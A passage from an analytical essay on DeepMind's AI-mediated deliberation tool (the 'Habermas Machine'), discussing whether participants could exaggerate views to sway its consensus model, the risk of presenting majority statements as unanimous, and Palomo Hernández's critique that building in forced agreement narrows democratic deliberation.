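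The theorem doesn't establish how often such opportunities arise, or whether people would know enough to use them. It applies most directly when participants submit rankings. In the simulated election they submit opinions instead, and they can't easily tell how a change in wording will affect the predicted rankings or the drafts. Exaggeration could also backfire, since Jarrett and colleagues observed that the mediation system tends to disregard outlying critiques. An egalitarian rule seems more vulnerable to exaggeration, because the least satisfied member's score decides the result, and sounding impossible to please may be enough to make someone that member.

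*Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of people who know that a platform will merge their reported opinions from several networks into one consensus. Merging the networks dilutes manipulation by default, but it can make manipulation worse if lying is easier on some networks than on others, or if merging gives people with extreme opinions a more central position. Reported opinions also make the population look more polarised than it is. If people in a deliberation also exaggerated their opinions, but did so less at the end than at the start, the group would seem to have converged without anyone changing their mind.

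Nobody appears to have tested whether real participants exaggerate to influence a consensus reward model. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) measures how often language models in small elections find a false ballot that gets the voter a better outcome. This matters if AI agents vote on people's behalf, but it doesn't show what people would do. The closest work on deliberation is Gudiño-Rosero's *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which uses data from a 2023 UK experiment to study how deliberately manipulative text can distort a consensus written by a language model.

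The DeepMind experiments can't settle whether people would misrepresent their views to influence the group's statement, because the statement had no consequences for participants and gave them little reason to do so. Tessler and colleagues say that users must be prepared to contribute in good faith, and acknowledge that people in ordinary deliberation sometimes adopt extreme positions to gain influence. Researchers could test this directly by paying some participants according to how close the final statement came to a position they favoured, then comparing their opinions and results with those of unpaid groups.

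### A majority view presented as everyone's

Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present a consensus statement as unanimous, misrepresent the minority, or use the statement to justify an action that the group's views don't support. The statements' wording makes this easy. The speed-limit statement begins "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate", although two of the three people it represents wanted at least some limits lowered.

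The risk of misrepresenting someone is considerable even when the system works well. The full 2022 system won unanimous support in only 40.8% of divided rounds. In the other rounds, a statement written as "we" would have misrepresented at least one member of the group.

Publishing the votes next to the statement would largely solve this. One sentence is enough: "Four of five members agreed, and one objected because the statement doesn't lower the limit in towns." The votes must come from people, as *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* also insists for any statement an AI writes, because a predicted vote would attribute views to members that they hadn't expressed. But the organiser can't stop a newspaper or minister from quoting the statement without the votes.

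### Whether agreement is the right goal

Some critics would object to the Habermas Machine even if every statement were specific, true and honestly endorsed. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that its design reflects a narrow idea of democracy. The system must produce a statement, so a discussion can't end with members finding their positions irreconcilable. He concludes that the designers have made agreement necessary, even though democratic deliberation can succeed without it.

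Palomo Hernández also thinks they have misread Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. In his reading, Habermas requires people to be open to agreement while they argue, but doesn't require them to reach it, and even calls consensus "unattainable". The results of deliberation must also remain open to challenge (fallibility), and so must its topics and procedures (reflexivity). The machine's designers chose which questions groups could discuss, though Palomo Hernández accepts that the tool would also work with questions chosen by the participants.

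Palomo Hernández's other main objection is that participants never argue with each other. They write twice and evaluate statements twice, always in private, and the machine handles every other step. He thinks deliberation should help people work out what they ought to want by giving each other reasons, but the machine takes their preferences as given and searches for the text that best satisfies them.

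This reflects an older view that democracy needs visible disagreement. Palomo Hernández cites the political theorists Chantal Mouffe and Hannah Arendt for the idea that conflict is unavoidable in politics. A published disagreement lets the losing side find allies and reopen the question later, which is harder if the official record is phrased as what "we believe".

*Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) describes Recursive Public, a project led by the think tank Chatham House and the Taiwanese participation group vTaiwan. The project's team also feared that emphasising consensus would hide the variety of opinions. They used language models to group related statements into themes and displayed them in a coloured diagram. Representatives of vTaiwan said they use such statements only as a starting point for negotiations in person.

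Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They write that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse one as a form of "settled disagreement" because it fairly reflects the deliberation. They say that any real use of the tool should be part of a larger deliberative process with a carefully selected and balanced group of participants. The designers have since added that a statement could set out where the group agrees and where it differs, and that people should treat the machine's output as a proposal to criticise, change or reject.

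This reply answers the charge that the result can't be challenged. Nothing in the design makes a statement binding, and the critique round invites objections. Palomo Hernández's claim that participants changed their views because the machine imposed a potential agreement on them is also weak, since views converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won. But he is right that participants can't exchange arguments directly and that the procedure always picks a winner. A draft that recorded an irreconcilable disagreement could win only if the members ranked it highly.

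The designers' reply also makes the endorsement ratings harder to interpret. The researchers asked participants whether they personally agreed with a statement. If some said yes because it fairly described a disagreement, high endorsement doesn't show that the group agreed on what to do. It would help to ask separately "Do you support what this statement proposes?" and "Does it fairly describe where we agree and differ?" A reward model trained on answers to the second question would give high scores to statements that record disagreement well, and could use the same inputs and selection method as one trained on answers to the first.

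Palomo Hernández acknowledges that he studied only what the designers had published, because nobody outside their experiments had used the tool. His analysis shows what the procedure leaves out, but not how much participants or the public lose as a result. The designers have shown that paid participants liked the statements when no decision depended on them. Only a trial with a real decision at stake could show whether a published group statement discourages later dissent or gives dissenters something specific to argue against.
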